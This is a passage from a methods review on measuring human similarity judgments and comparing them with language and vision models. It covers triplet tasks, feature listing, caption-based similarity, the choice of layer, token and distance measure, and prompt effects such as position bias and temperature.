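Whether people pair two items in a triplet depends on the third. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people might pair a tomato with milk when the third item is a table, because both are food, but might pair the milk with wine if that is the third item. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which used anchored triplets of material photographs, people judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper but not when it was tin.

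Such cases have two possible explanations. The similarities may stay the same, with milk and wine a closer pair than milk and tomato. Or the third item may change which properties people consider, as when a lipstick draws attention to the tomato's redness. The sparse embedding can represent only the first, because it gives each pair one similarity that applies in every triplet. If people do shift their attention, the embedding averages over the shifts. The gap between 64% and 68% is small, so such effects can only be small in the pooled THINGS data, although they may be larger in triplets chosen to produce them.

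Averaging over many third items is meant to give a similarity that doesn't depend on any particular context. But within-category triplets are even rarer in a random sample from THINGS, which has 27 broad categories, than in the earlier ten-category example. If the 27 categories were equal in size, 89% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories, about 11% would contain exactly two from the same category, and only 0.14% would contain three from the same category. That 0.14% is about 6,400 of the 4.7 million judgments, or roughly 240 per category. The real categories differ in size, so the within-category share is somewhat higher, but still small.

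People agree on comparisons among unrelated things, even when several answers are defensible, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* reports agreement even for randomly chosen words that are mostly only weakly related. Cross-category triplets are therefore informative about the broad layout of concepts.

Zheng and colleagues' results show how little such triplets reveal within a category. They used each object's similarity to the centre of its category to predict how typical people considered it. The correlation was .69 for weapons and .67 for vehicles, but only .34 for tools and −.14 for animals. The embedding reliably separates animals from everything else, but it apparently contained little information about which animals are typical.

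More triplet data slightly improves predictions of similarity within a category. Hebart and colleagues compared their old and new embeddings with eight sets of similarity ratings, each covering items from a single category. They computed the predicted similarities using only items from that category as the third item in each triplet. The larger data set improved the predictions in seven of the eight, by .041 on average. These comparisons nearly test triplets against ratings of the same items, but the ratings used a different task and often different images, so either difference could cause a mismatch. For fine distinctions, a researcher would do better to sample triplets within categories than to collect more random ones.

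### Listing and checking features

Triplets don't show why people chose as they did. Someone who puts a tomato with a lipstick could be thinking of colour, size or something else. Verbal reports can supply the missing properties. In feature listing, people write down what they know about each concept, such as "has stripes" or "is a tool". The researcher then gives each concept a vector with one entry per feature and compares the vectors, for instance by cosine similarity.

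When listing a concept's features, people leave out true ones that don't come to mind. Suppose they list "is a cat", "has stripes" and "is dangerous" for a tiger, and "is a cat", "has spots" and "runs fast" for a leopard. The two lists share one feature out of three, so their cosine similarity is .33. Feature verification corrects this by asking people whether each feature applies to each concept. People will agree that both animals are dangerous and run fast, so each now has four features, three of them shared, and the similarity rises to .75.

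Verification takes a lot of questions, though. One of the largest collections of listed features that Zheng and colleagues discuss has 5,929 features for 638 concepts, or about 3.8 million combinations. They also point out that listed features usually don't come in degrees, so an object is either heavy or not. People also don't think to list properties that matter only in unusual situations, such as that a tomato can be thrown.

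Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, collected labels for 92 photographs in two steps. First, 15 people wrote labels for visible features, such as "eye", and for categories, such as "animal". Another 14 people then judged which labels applied to which photographs. For each label, two photographs had a dissimilarity of 1 if the label applied to only one of them and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum over the labels gave the full dissimilarity matrix. The researchers tuned the weights to fit similarity judgments from 16 other people, who had arranged the photographs on a screen, and tested the result on photographs left out of the tuning.

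Category labels predicted the arrangements better than any layer of two image-recognition networks. Most models built from visible features did worse than the networks' last layers. Labels for colours, textures and contours predicted poorly, but labels for object parts did better. Category labels may have done well partly because the photographs included people, animals, natural objects and artefacts, so a few category words could predict much of the arrangements.

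Feature lists and triplets contain much of the same information. For 413 objects, Zheng and colleagues used the triplet embedding to predict the 100 most widely shared listed features. They scored each prediction by how often an object with the feature ranked above one without it, where chance is .5. The median score was .90. When they instead predicted the embedding's dimensions from the listed features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was .58, so the lists don't account for everything that guided people's choices. Suresh and colleagues also collected both kinds of data for the same 30 words when they compared people with GPT-3.

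### Free association

In a free-association task, people see a cue word and give the first word or words that come to mind. The researcher counts how often each cue produces each response, treats the counts as the cue's vector and compares the vectors. Two cues are similar if they produce the same responses, even if neither produces the other. Counting how often one cue produces the other would be more direct, but most pairs of words would score zero.

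Associations cover events, places and feelings that people might not list as features. But a count of responses treats "dog" and "meow" the same way as responses to "cat", so it mixes similarity in kind with association. The task also favours strong associations over shared properties. Few people would respond to "whale" or "bat" with "mammal", although most would agree that both are mammals if asked.

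### Descriptions as a stand-in for judgments

Descriptions are attractive because the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of items. In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) tested whether descriptions could replace ratings. They used six sets of 120 images that already had pairwise similarity judgments. Each set has 7,140 pairs but needed only about 1,800 descriptions, or 15 per image. In all, 328 people wrote descriptions of at least five words.

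The researchers turned the text into vectors in two ways. They ran the free descriptions through BERT, an early language model, and averaged the vectors for each image. They also took short labels for the images, such as "red onion", and got their vectors from ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that draws on a database of common-sense relations. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of their vectors, after reweighting the dimensions to fit the human judgments. The table shows the share of variance in the judgments that each method explained for images left out of the fitting.

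| Source of similarities | Animals | Cars | Fruits | Vegetables | Furniture | Various | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | .72 | .86 | .38 | .43 | .63 | .73 | .63 |
| Free descriptions | .52 | .53 | .23 | .40 | .47 | .62 | .46 |
| Labels and descriptions | .74 | .85 | .44 | .54 | .64 | .76 | .66 |
| Image-recognition network | .74 | .58 | .36 | .35 | .35 | .54 | .49 |

Text alone explained about two-thirds of the variance, more than the image network explained from the pictures. The longer descriptions did worse than the labels, perhaps because averaging many sentences blurs what they have in common. For cars, even just checking whether two images had the same label explained 69% of the variance before any fitting.

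These figures overstate how much work descriptions save. The reweighting used human judgments on five-sixths of the images, or 4,950 pairs in each set. Without reweighting, the labels explained only 35% of the variance and the descriptions 23%. A researcher without ratings should expect results closer to these lower numbers from this method.

*Words are all you need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence for the idea. Its main analysis did not use reweighting, and it added sounds and videos. It also collected short tags through a chain of participants, each of whom rated the tags that earlier people had given an item, flagged bad ones and added any that were missing. For 100 videos of human activities, the similarity of the final tags correlated with people's similarity ratings at .74, or about 55% of the variance. Rating every pair of 1,000 such clips five times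 would take about 2.5 million judgments, so tagging is a useful approximation that needs far fewer judgments.

The quality of the words made a large difference. The first person's tags reached only .44, a single highly rated tag from the end of the chain reached .35, and the category labels that came with the videos reached .64. For the image sets, software-generated captions correlated with the human judgments at only .29 on average, so much of the agreement depended on using the participants' own words.

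The word vectors also account for some of the correlation, which creates a problem for measuring alignment. When Marjieh and colleagues counted nearly identical tags instead of comparing the tags' average vectors, the correlation for videos fell from .74 to .56. The vectors add a model's knowledge of which words have similar meanings. A matrix built this way is therefore a poor standard for judging another language model, because the two may agree for reasons unrelated to the participants. Comparing the texts by word counts avoids this problem. For images, one such method did about as well with people's captions as the best vision model did with the pictures.

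### Properties that are hard to name

Descriptions can only reflect differences that people put into words. Marjieh and colleagues give the example of musical chords, which trained musicians can describe in detail, while novices may lack the vocabulary even if they hear the differences. In the image experiments, combining the caption and picture vectors gave the best predictions, so each contained information that the other lacked. Even these predictions matched people's ratings less closely than people's ratings match one another.

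Two groups of participants rated the same 100 voice recordings of actors, one judging how similar the emotions were and the other how similar the voices were. The two sets of ratings correlated at only .33, which shows how much an instruction can change a similarity matrix. Captions predicted the voice ratings about as well as the reliability of the ratings allowed, but fell short of that limit for emotions. The voice ratings formed two clear groups, men and women, and everyone has words for that distinction, so the result doesn't show that voices are easy to describe in general.

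### Stated reasons

Researchers can also ask people how they made their judgments. To turn the answers into a matrix, researchers have to code the reasons as properties, then either score every item on each property or count how often people cite a shared property for a given pair. The result depends on the coding, and a reason someone gives for one pair may not apply to another.

After the arrangement task in Jozwik and colleagues' study, 15 of the 16 participants said they had grouped the photographs by category, and the categories they named matched the clusters in the averaged data. Most also said they had used shape and colour within the groups, but the colour and contour labels predicted the arrangements poorly. The participants may still have been right, because differences within groups contribute little to the overall arrangement of such a varied set, and a word like "curved" captures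 little of an object's shape. Testing the claim would require comparing photographs within each group, using measured shapes and colours instead of labels.

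## Reading a model from its internal vectors

To compare people's judgments with a model's internal vectors, a researcher has to decide which vectors to use and how to compute similarities from them. The researcher also needs access to the model's activations, so Shani and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors aren't available to outsiders.

### Why a word has no single vector

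Older methods such as word2vec and fastText give each word one fixed vector, so "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, also starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, but each layer then updates every token's vector using information from other tokens. The word "bats" therefore gets different hidden states after "the cave was full of" than after "the team bought new", although its input vectors are the same.

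Words that span several tokens have even more vectors. The items that Shani's group used averaged 1.65 tokens in some model families and up to 2.35 in another. In a model with 32 layers, a two-token word has 66 vectors in a single sentence, counting the input layer, and 64 of them will usually be different when the word appears in another sentence.

### Choosing a layer

The input layer is the simplest choice. It needs no surrounding text, so it suits experiments in which people judge isolated words. But the model has not yet done any processing at that point, and a word that spans several tokens still has a separate vector for each token.

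*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used this reading for 40 German nouns, which form 9,880 odd-one-out triplets. The RSA correlation with people's choices was .53 for word2vec and .51 for fastText, but .24 to .37 for two versions of BERT and .14 for GPT-2. The comparison left out every layer in which GPT-2 combines information across tokens, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 organises nouns less like people than word2vec does.

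Later layers usually match human categories better. Shani and colleagues measured an average match of about .45 at the input layer and .55 at each model's best layer. The size of this gain is uncertain. An appendix table lists much lower input-layer scores for the three source data sets taken separately (below .3 for BERT-large and below .04 for Llama-3.1-70B). Also, the best of many layers will tend to score higher than any single layer chosen in advance, even if all the layers are equally good.

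That second problem applies to any study that reports each model's best layer, including the one by Linhardt and colleagues. Suppose 30 layers all have a true choice accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. The highest-scoring layer would score about 81.6% on the 2,539 triplets in that study, and about 86% on 200 triplets. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. It can't explain the study's larger differences, such as the gap between pretrained Qwen-2.5 models, which scored 66% or 67%, and versions with further training to follow instructions, which scored 78% to 80%.

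How accuracy changes across layers depends on the model. In the pretrained model OpenELM-1.1B, accuracy rose almost steadily until the last third of the network, while in Gemma2-2B it had two separate peaks. A layer number alone also doesn't identify which vector was read, because each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Linhardt's group read the two blocks' outputs and the residual stream. The residual stream is a sensible default because it often gave the highest accuracy and fluctuated less from layer to layer.

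The best layer also depends on which human data the model is compared with. Shani and colleagues found that the layers that best separated categories were worse than the input layer at reflecting how typical each item was of its category. A researcher who picks the layer that best separates categories may therefore conclude that the model lacks typicality information that is stronger in another layer.

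*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed layer-by-layer results. Participants in a brain-imaging study had arranged 100 photographs by similarity in a multi-arrangement task. The researchers ran captions of the photographs through five language models and used RSA to compare the caption vectors with each person's arrangement. In the two best models, alignment peaked in the middle-to-late layers rather than at the end. This is plausible for models developed from next-word predictors, since the final layers of such a network have to prepare a specific output.

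In Qwen3 Embedding, one of these models, the similarity structure best matched activity in face- and body-selective brain regions at layer 24, but best matched activity in place-selective regions at layer 31. So no single layer contains all of the model's human-like structure. The best layer can also change between versions of a model. Shani's group found that the layer with the best category match in OLMo-7B moved from 29 to 23 during training.

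Researchers should therefore report the score at every layer, or choose the layer without using the judgments they test the model on. For example, they can choose the layer using half the items and report its score on the other half. Bavaresco and colleagues plot the score at every layer for their two best models, but their main scores use the best layer for each participant, so those scores are somewhat inflated.

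### Choosing a token

In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. If a model splits "candelabra" into "cand", "el" and "abra", the vector for "cand" could just as well belong to the start of "candidate". Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole word, which is the argument for using it, as Linhardt's group did.

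Shani and colleagues instead averaged over all the word's tokens. They had compared this average with the first token, the last token and an average over the whole sentence, in eight models with eight prompts, and it gave the most consistent category scores. That is a good practical reason to prefer it, but consistency doesn't show that the model relies on this vector.

Which vector can represent a whole sentence depends on the model. BERT processes text in both directions and has a special token whose hidden state is meant to represent the sentence, so Bavaresco and colleagues used that. For GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, they used the hidden state of the last token. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding are text embedders, meaning developers trained them further to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. These two matched people's arrangements better than the other three models did on the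 same captions.

Some of the gap between Llama 3.1 and the embedders may come from the readout, so the gap alone doesn't show that Llama encodes less information about the photographs. An embedder's training directly shapes the vector that the researcher later reads, whereas Llama's last hidden state mainly serves to predict the next word. A paper should state exactly which token or average it used for each model, especially when it ranks models of different types, so that readers can judge the readout's effect.

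### Choosing the surrounding text

A researcher can present a word alone, place it in a neutral sentence, or supply enough text to make the intended meaning clear. Shani's group used "This is a {word}." after trying alternatives such as "The concept of {word} is". In a left-to-right model, only the part of the template before the word affects the word's vectors, while in BERT the part after it does too.

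In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further and left the concept's word out of the prompt. They gave Llama 3 70B a series of worked examples, each with a definition, an arrow and the defined word, followed by a new definition and an arrow, such as "Earth's natural satellite ⇒". They used the hidden state at this last arrow, in the next-to-last layer, as the vector for the concept. At that point the model has processed the definition and is about to produce the word.

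This avoids the problem of ambiguous words, and the model's answer provides a check. With 24 examples, it produced the right word for 89% of the object concepts in THINGS. The researchers then compared the vectors with three kinds of human data:

| Source of vectors | Correlation with rated similarity, SimLex-999 | Odd-one-out accuracy, THINGS | Accuracy in assigning objects to categories |
|---|---|---|---|
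| fastText | .46 | 43.5% | 77.9% |
| DeConf, one vector per word sense | .51 | 49.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, definitions and examples | .78 | 52.4% | 90.6% |

The new vectors did far better than both alternatives on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs whose ratings separate similarity from association. The DeConf vectors, which combine word2vec with a dictionary database, closed about 70% of the gap between fastText and Llama on the THINGS triplets, where the ceiling was 67.7%. Much of Llama's advantage over fastText on that task may therefore come from having the right word sense and some dictionary knowledge. Llama's errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture.

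The number of examples also affected the similarity matrix. The matrix from one example correlated at .80 with the matrix from 120, and the matrix from 24 examples correlated at .97. With very few examples, the measured structure depends partly on which ones the researcher picks. The best argument for this readout is that the matrix changes little beyond 24 examples.

The main objection is that the definitions add information. If the definitions of a violin and a trumpet both contain "musical instrument", their vectors may be similar partly because the definitions share wording. People doing the THINGS task saw photographs without definitions. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. The result is strong evidence that human-like structure is available in the model under these conditions, but weaker evidence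 that the structure is present whenever the model processes the word.

Researchers can also use context to change the structure deliberately. Xu and colleagues gave the model two examples showing the extremes of a property, such as the size of a whale and of an ant, and then asked it to rate other animals. They placed each animal's vector along the line between the two extremes. Over 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation with people's ratings was .82. The same animal can therefore have one position for size and another for speed, which is harder to represent with a single fixed vector per word.

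When captions replace photographs, their wording is also part of the context. Bavaresco and colleagues used one set of captions written by crowdworkers and five sets generated by image-captioning models. With Qwen3 Embedding, all five machine-written sets matched people's arrangements better than the crowdworkers' captions did, although the photographs and the judgments were the same. Researchers should report the full prompt and how much the score changes with a few reasonable alternatives. The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between a model's vectors and its own answers, the subject of *From Associations to Activations* (2026).

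### Letting an image's context change the similarities

Vision models normally give an image the same vector regardless of which other images appear with it. People seem to be more flexible, grouping a horse-drawn cart with a dog when they are thinking about animals and with a canoe when they are thinking about transport. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tested whether adding this flexibility to the readout improves alignment with people.

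The method computes the similarity of images i and j in the context of image c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two images' vectors, scaled to length 1, and A(c) is a matrix of weights that a small network computes from the context image. If A(c) leaves the vectors unchanged, s is ordinary cosine similarity. As a simplified example, suppose the first coordinate stands for "animal" and the second for "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (.7, .7). The cart is equally similar to both. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight of the first coordinate, the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 1.4 and its similarity to the canoe stays at .7.

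The researchers tested three vision models and "human-aligned" versions of them, already trained on human-like similarity judgments. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy.

| Model | Original vectors | One fixed adjustment | Weights that depend on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | .536 | .590 | .657 |
| SigLIP | .471 | .582 | .682 |
| ViT | .386 | .460 | .539 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | .577 | .598 | .687 |
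| SigLIP, human-aligned | .571 | .595 | .685 |
| ViT, human-aligned | .579 | .585 | .672 |

The researchers fitted both adjustments to about a million human trials, so the last two columns show how well the vectors can match human judgments after training. The difference between those columns, .07 to .10, is the fairest measure of the effect of context. The readout also changes which model looks most human-like. Among the three original models, DINOv2 scores higher than SigLIP with unadjusted vectors, but SigLIP scores higher when the weights depend on context.

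The human odd-one-out answers, however, were inferred from a different task. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the centre. The researchers turned each trial into six triplets, each with the two chosen images and one rejected image, and counted the rejected image as the odd one out. But two images can each resemble the centre without resembling each other. Someone who sees a horse-drawn cart in the centre, for example, might pick a horse and a lorry. The answer counted as correct also depends on the central image, which the context-free readouts never use, so some gain from adding context was almost guaranteed. The size of that gain may not carry over to ordinary odd-one-out judgments.

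### The narrow cone and subtracting the mean

Cosine similarity works well when vectors point in many directions, but in transformers they often lie in a narrow cone. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in the upper layers of models such as GPT-2, even randomly chosen words have very high cosine similarities. If random pairs average .99, two vectors with a similarity of .95 are unusually different, although .95 would normally suggest that they are nearly identical.

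The main cause is a large component that all the vectors share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this component by averaging the vectors of many different tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, the average had a length of 379, and a typical token's vector differed from it by only about .3 times that length. If each vector is the average plus a difference r times as long, and the differences point in unrelated directions, the cosine between two vectors is about 1/(1 + r²). With r = .3, the cosine is about .92 for two tokens that share only the average.

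High similarities would do no harm if they all rose by the same amount, because the order of the pairs would stay the same. But a shared component can also change the order. Here are three invented two-dimensional vectors, where the first coordinate separates animals from tools:

| Item | Original vector | After subtracting the mean, (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (12, 2) | (2, 2) |
| wolf | (12, −1) | (2, −1) |
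| hammer | (6, −1) | (−4, −1) |

| Pair | Original cosine | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | .969 | .32 |
| wolf–hammer | .997 | −.76 |
| dog–hammer | .946 | −.86 |

Centring the vectors, which means subtracting their mean, changes the wolf's nearest neighbour by cosine from the hammer to the dog. The original vectors all point roughly along the first axis, so moving from 12 to 6 along that axis changes a vector's length much more than its direction. Cosine depends only on direction, so it reflects little of the difference between animals and tools, and small differences in the second coordinate determine which pair is closest.

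*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* uses a different correction from centring. It subtracts the average cosine of random pairs from each score, which makes the scores easier to interpret but lowers every pair's score in a layer by the same amount. The wolf would therefore still be closest to the hammer, and the correction can't change an RSA correlation or a choice accuracy.

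Researchers disagree about what a high average cosine shows. *IsoScore* (2021) and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) point out that it mainly reflects how far the mean lies from the origin. Subtracting the mean brings the average close to zero whatever the shape of the cloud, so a low average after centring doesn't prove that the vectors are well spread out. This is a fair criticism of describing the vectors as a cone, but it supports centring them to remove the offset.

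Centring is a problem when there are few items, because the result then depends on which items are in the set. With only two items, subtracting their mean leaves opposite vectors with a cosine of −1, even if the items are as similar as a violin and a viola. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) avoids centring because centring K vectors on their own mean leaves at most K − 1 independent directions. The obvious solution is to estimate the mean from a large, separate sample of words.

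Subtracting even a well-estimated mean may not be enough. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity in transformers. If such a dimension also varies a lot between words, it will still dominate after centring. Whitening rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes it for tests of bias in word vectors. With few items, however, whitening can erase the structure among them. If a researcher whitens 30 items in a 4,096-dimensional space using only those 30 vectors, every pair will normally end up equally similar.

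Centring may make little difference, as with Linhardt and colleagues' triplets. But it takes only one line of code, so a paper that uses cosine similarity should report scores with and without it, along with the set of words used to compute the mean.

### Choosing a distance measure

In the example above, Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, would have paired the dog with the wolf even before centring. The dog and wolf are 3 apart, the wolf and hammer are 6 apart, and subtracting the mean changes neither distance. But Euclidean distance also counts differences in vector length, which may have little to do with meaning. The context-sensitivity study scaled its image vectors to length 1 because earlier work had found no useful category information in their length. Cosine similarity ignores length, which is the main argument for using it, preferably after centring.

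Cosine can still depend heavily on a few extreme coordinates. The vectors (100, 3, −3) and (100, −3, 3) have a cosine of .996, although they disagree on everything except the first coordinate. Xu and colleagues therefore also used Spearman correlation between vectors, which replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector. For these two it gives .5. (This is a separate choice from using Spearman correlation to compare two similarity matrices in RSA.)

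In their comparison with human data, cosine seemed to reflect similarity in meaning, while Spearman seemed to reflect both similarity and association. The choice of measure could therefore affect whether a model puts "cat" nearer to "rat" or to "meow". For the older word vectors, Xu and colleagues used whichever measure agreed best with the human data. This gave the methods competing with theirs a fair chance, but it also made the choice of readout depend partly on the human data.

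The order of the distances may be more trustworthy than their size. Linhardt and colleagues checked whether the vectors favoured one option more clearly when more people agreed on the answer. The correlation was below .4 for every model, including those that matched the majority's choice about as often as a typical person did. Such a model's vectors can serve as a decent guide to which word most people will pick, but not to how many will pick it.

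## Reading a model from its answers

A researcher who can't see a model's vectors can still give it the task that people did and treat its answers as data. The researcher then doesn't have to choose a layer, token or distance measure. Studdiford and colleagues tested their 77 models this way because there is no general method for finding which activations carry knowledge of meaning in models from different families. They also thought it fairer to give people and models the same test. But the researcher still has to make other choices, such as how to word the question, which option to list first and what to do with an unusable answer.

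### Ratings on a scale

Pairwise rating needs the least adaptation. The prompt contains two items and a scale, and the model replies with a number. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, collected such ratings from GPT models for six sets of perceptual stimuli, and the ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six. Researchers can also change the type of input while keeping the question the same. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, models rated pairs of words and pairs of photographs.

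Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several models rate the visual similarity of pairs of rocks from 1 to 9, using 360 photographs (64,620 pairs). With the first prompt, GPT-4o gave lower ratings than people did. The researchers then told it, in a second prompt, to use the whole scale and to prefer the middle when unsure. This spread the ratings out, but GPT-4o's ratings under the two prompts still correlated at .923, so the wording changed the numbers more than their order. Nonmetric MDS, a version of multidimensional scaling that uses only the order of the dissimilarities, gave nearly the same space for both prompts.

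A model that replies with one whole number can give those 64,620 pairs only nine different values, so there are thousands of ties. Token probabilities can break them. Suppose a model gives probabilities of .2, .5 and .3 to the answers 2, 3 and 4 for one pair, and .1, .5 and .4 for another. The most likely answer is 3 both times, but the probability-weighted means are 3.1 and 3.3. Sanders and colleagues computed such means for GPT-4o from its 20 most likely answers. The software they used for the other models didn't provide probabilities, so they had to use single-number answers for those models. Some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from this finer readout.

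### Predicting how people categorise rocks

The study's main test was whether the spaces built from these ratings could predict a different kind of behaviour. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. Sanders and colleagues predicted their responses with the generalized context model, in which a rock tends to go to the category whose known members are closest to it. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between rocks i and j, their similarity is

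sᵢⱼ = exp(−c dᵢⱼ)

and the probability of putting rock i in category J is

P(J | i) = (1 − ε) (Σ sᵢⱼ over members of J)^γ / Σ_K (Σ sᵢₖ over members of K)^γ + ε/10

Here c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, γ sets how decisively people choose, and ε is the share of pure guesses. The model had only these three adjustable parameters for predicting 1,200 response proportions, so its predictions depended mostly on the distances. An extended version added five rock properties that people had rated, and a weight for each dimension.

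| Source of the eight-dimensional space | Mean correlation with human dimensions | Variance explained, three parameters | Variance explained, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o, second prompt | .750 | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | .722 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | .760 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | .690 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP, internal vectors | .651 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
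| ResNet-50, internal vectors | .544 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's categories better than the space from people's own similarity ratings. In the extended version, only GPT-4o's space still predicted them better, by less than one percentage point.

Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human matrix was noisy, and the result doesn't show that GPT-4o knows how people see rocks better than people do. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings work as a less noisy version of human perception. If so, people's underlying similarities might predict their categories at least as well when measured with more ratings per pair. A psychologist who needs a similarity space for hundreds of images may still get a better one from a model than from so few human ratings. How far this holds outside rocks is an open question.

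Qwen's space matched the human dimensions best, yet it predicted categories much worse than the human space did. This is probably because the matching procedure could stretch each dimension separately, which hides differences in how much each one counts. The three-parameter model couldn't do that. When the extended version added adjustable weights, Qwen's figure rose by almost 14 points, although the five added properties also contributed.

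The number of dimensions fitted also affected the measured similarity. GPT-4o's eight-dimensional space correlated with people's red–green dimension at only .32. When the researchers fitted ten dimensions and rotated them onto the human eight, the correlation rose to .80, so the ratings did contain the information about hue.

### Choices and the order of the options

For triplets, the prompt names the items and the model picks one. Studdiford and colleagues used anchored triplets and told the model to respond only with the item's name. Models without instruction training tend to continue a prompt rather than answer it, so for those models they added "Answer:" to the end of the prompt.

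Many models favour an option because of its place in the list. Suppose a model sees 100 anchored triplets. On 80 of them it picks whichever option comes first, and on the other 20 it chooses by meaning and matches people's choices 18 times.

| | Human choice listed first | Human choice listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 80 answered by position | 80 | 0 |
| Matches among the 20 answered by meaning | 18 | 18 |
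| Choice accuracy | 98% | 18% |

If the researcher randomises the order, the expected accuracy is halfway between the two, at 58%. This looks like a model that barely knows what people find similar, although it matched them 90% of the time when it went by meaning. In general, if b is the share of answers that depend on position and q is the accuracy of the rest,

accuracy = b/2 + (1 − b)q

so a larger b pulls the score towards 50%. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives the same figures for a model choosing between texts by people and texts by machines. They aren't far-fetched. On one of its data sets, GPT-4 picked the first text about 75% of the time.

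Randomising the order of the options prevents the scores of 98% and 18%, but readers can't tell from the resulting 58% that anything is wrong. Asking every question in both orders reveals the problem. In the example, the model would change its answer on 80 triplets and keep it on 20. A paper could report both the share of reversals and the accuracy on the stable answers.

The 90% on stable answers shouldn't replace the 58% as the model's score, because the stable triplets are probably the easy ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias in economic choices was concentrated where the two options were close in value. If the same is true of similarity judgments, position will matter most for fine distinctions within a category, which are already the hardest part of human similarity structure to measure.

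Token probabilities can show a preference that the model's answers do not. Suppose that for the anchor "cat", the model gives "meow" a probability of .9 when it is listed first and .3 when it is listed second, with the rest going to "rat". The model picks the first option both times, but "meow" has an average probability of .6 across the two orders, which indicates a preference for "meow".

Models differ in which answer positions they favour, which complicates ranking them. *SCOPE* (2025) tested models on four-option multiple-choice questions and found that ChatGPT and Llama models mostly favoured the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro also leaned towards the third. Showing each item in one fixed order could therefore give some models an accidental advantage over others.

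Larger models seem to have less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) put every correct answer on MMLU, a knowledge test, in the same position, then repeated the test for each of the other positions. Accuracy varied less with position in larger models. Worked examples in the prompt made the bias worse for a few models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. A large model's consistent accuracy on MMLU is only weak evidence that its similarity choices are free of position effects, because knowledge questions have a right answer and many similarity questions don't.

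Presentation order can also affect people's similarity judgments. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety and Liu (2024) repeated a well-known experiment that had shown this effect in people, and some models showed a human-like effect in some settings. Averaging over both orders would remove the effect from the model's data. If the human data come from a single order, this would correct only one side of the comparison.

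### Temperature, probabilities and unusable answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ at T = 1, then at temperature T the first has probability

p₁^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T))

With p₁ = .6 and p₂ = .4, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time at T = 1, 69% at T = .5 and practically always at T = .01. If people also prefer the first answer, choice accuracy on such triplets rises from 60% at T = 1 to nearly 100% at T = .01, with no change in the model. Studdiford and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings, which may differ between models, so these differences could explain part of the spread in the models' scores.

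A low temperature is useful when a researcher wants to know whether the model's preferred answer matches the majority's. But it makes a preference of .6 look as firm as one of .99, so an embedding fitted to such choices loses information about how close the options were. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this trade-off, if the developer makes them available.

"Reading the probabilities" can mean two quite different things. A researcher can ask a question and compare the probabilities of the possible answers, as in the example with "meow", or skip the question and measure the probability the model assigns to a piece of ordinary text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared this second method with three ways of asking, using tasks such as predicting a word or picking the better of two sentences. It found that the answers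 could not replace the direct measurement.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) adds that small models have more trouble than large ones with handling the question itself. To say which sentence is grammatical, a model has to handle the question as well as know the grammar. It can therefore give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, yet pick the wrong sentence when asked. Comparisons of prompted similarity judgments across model sizes probably have the same problem.

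Similarity has no obvious equivalent of the direct method. A researcher could compare the probabilities of "A cat is like a rat" and "A cat is like a meow", but these depend on what people tend to write, and people rarely write the second sentence. Name length also affects the comparison, because a name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A long name can therefore score lower than a short one for reasons unrelated to similarity. Having the model answer "1" or "2" solves the length problem, but any bias toward one label then affects the score.

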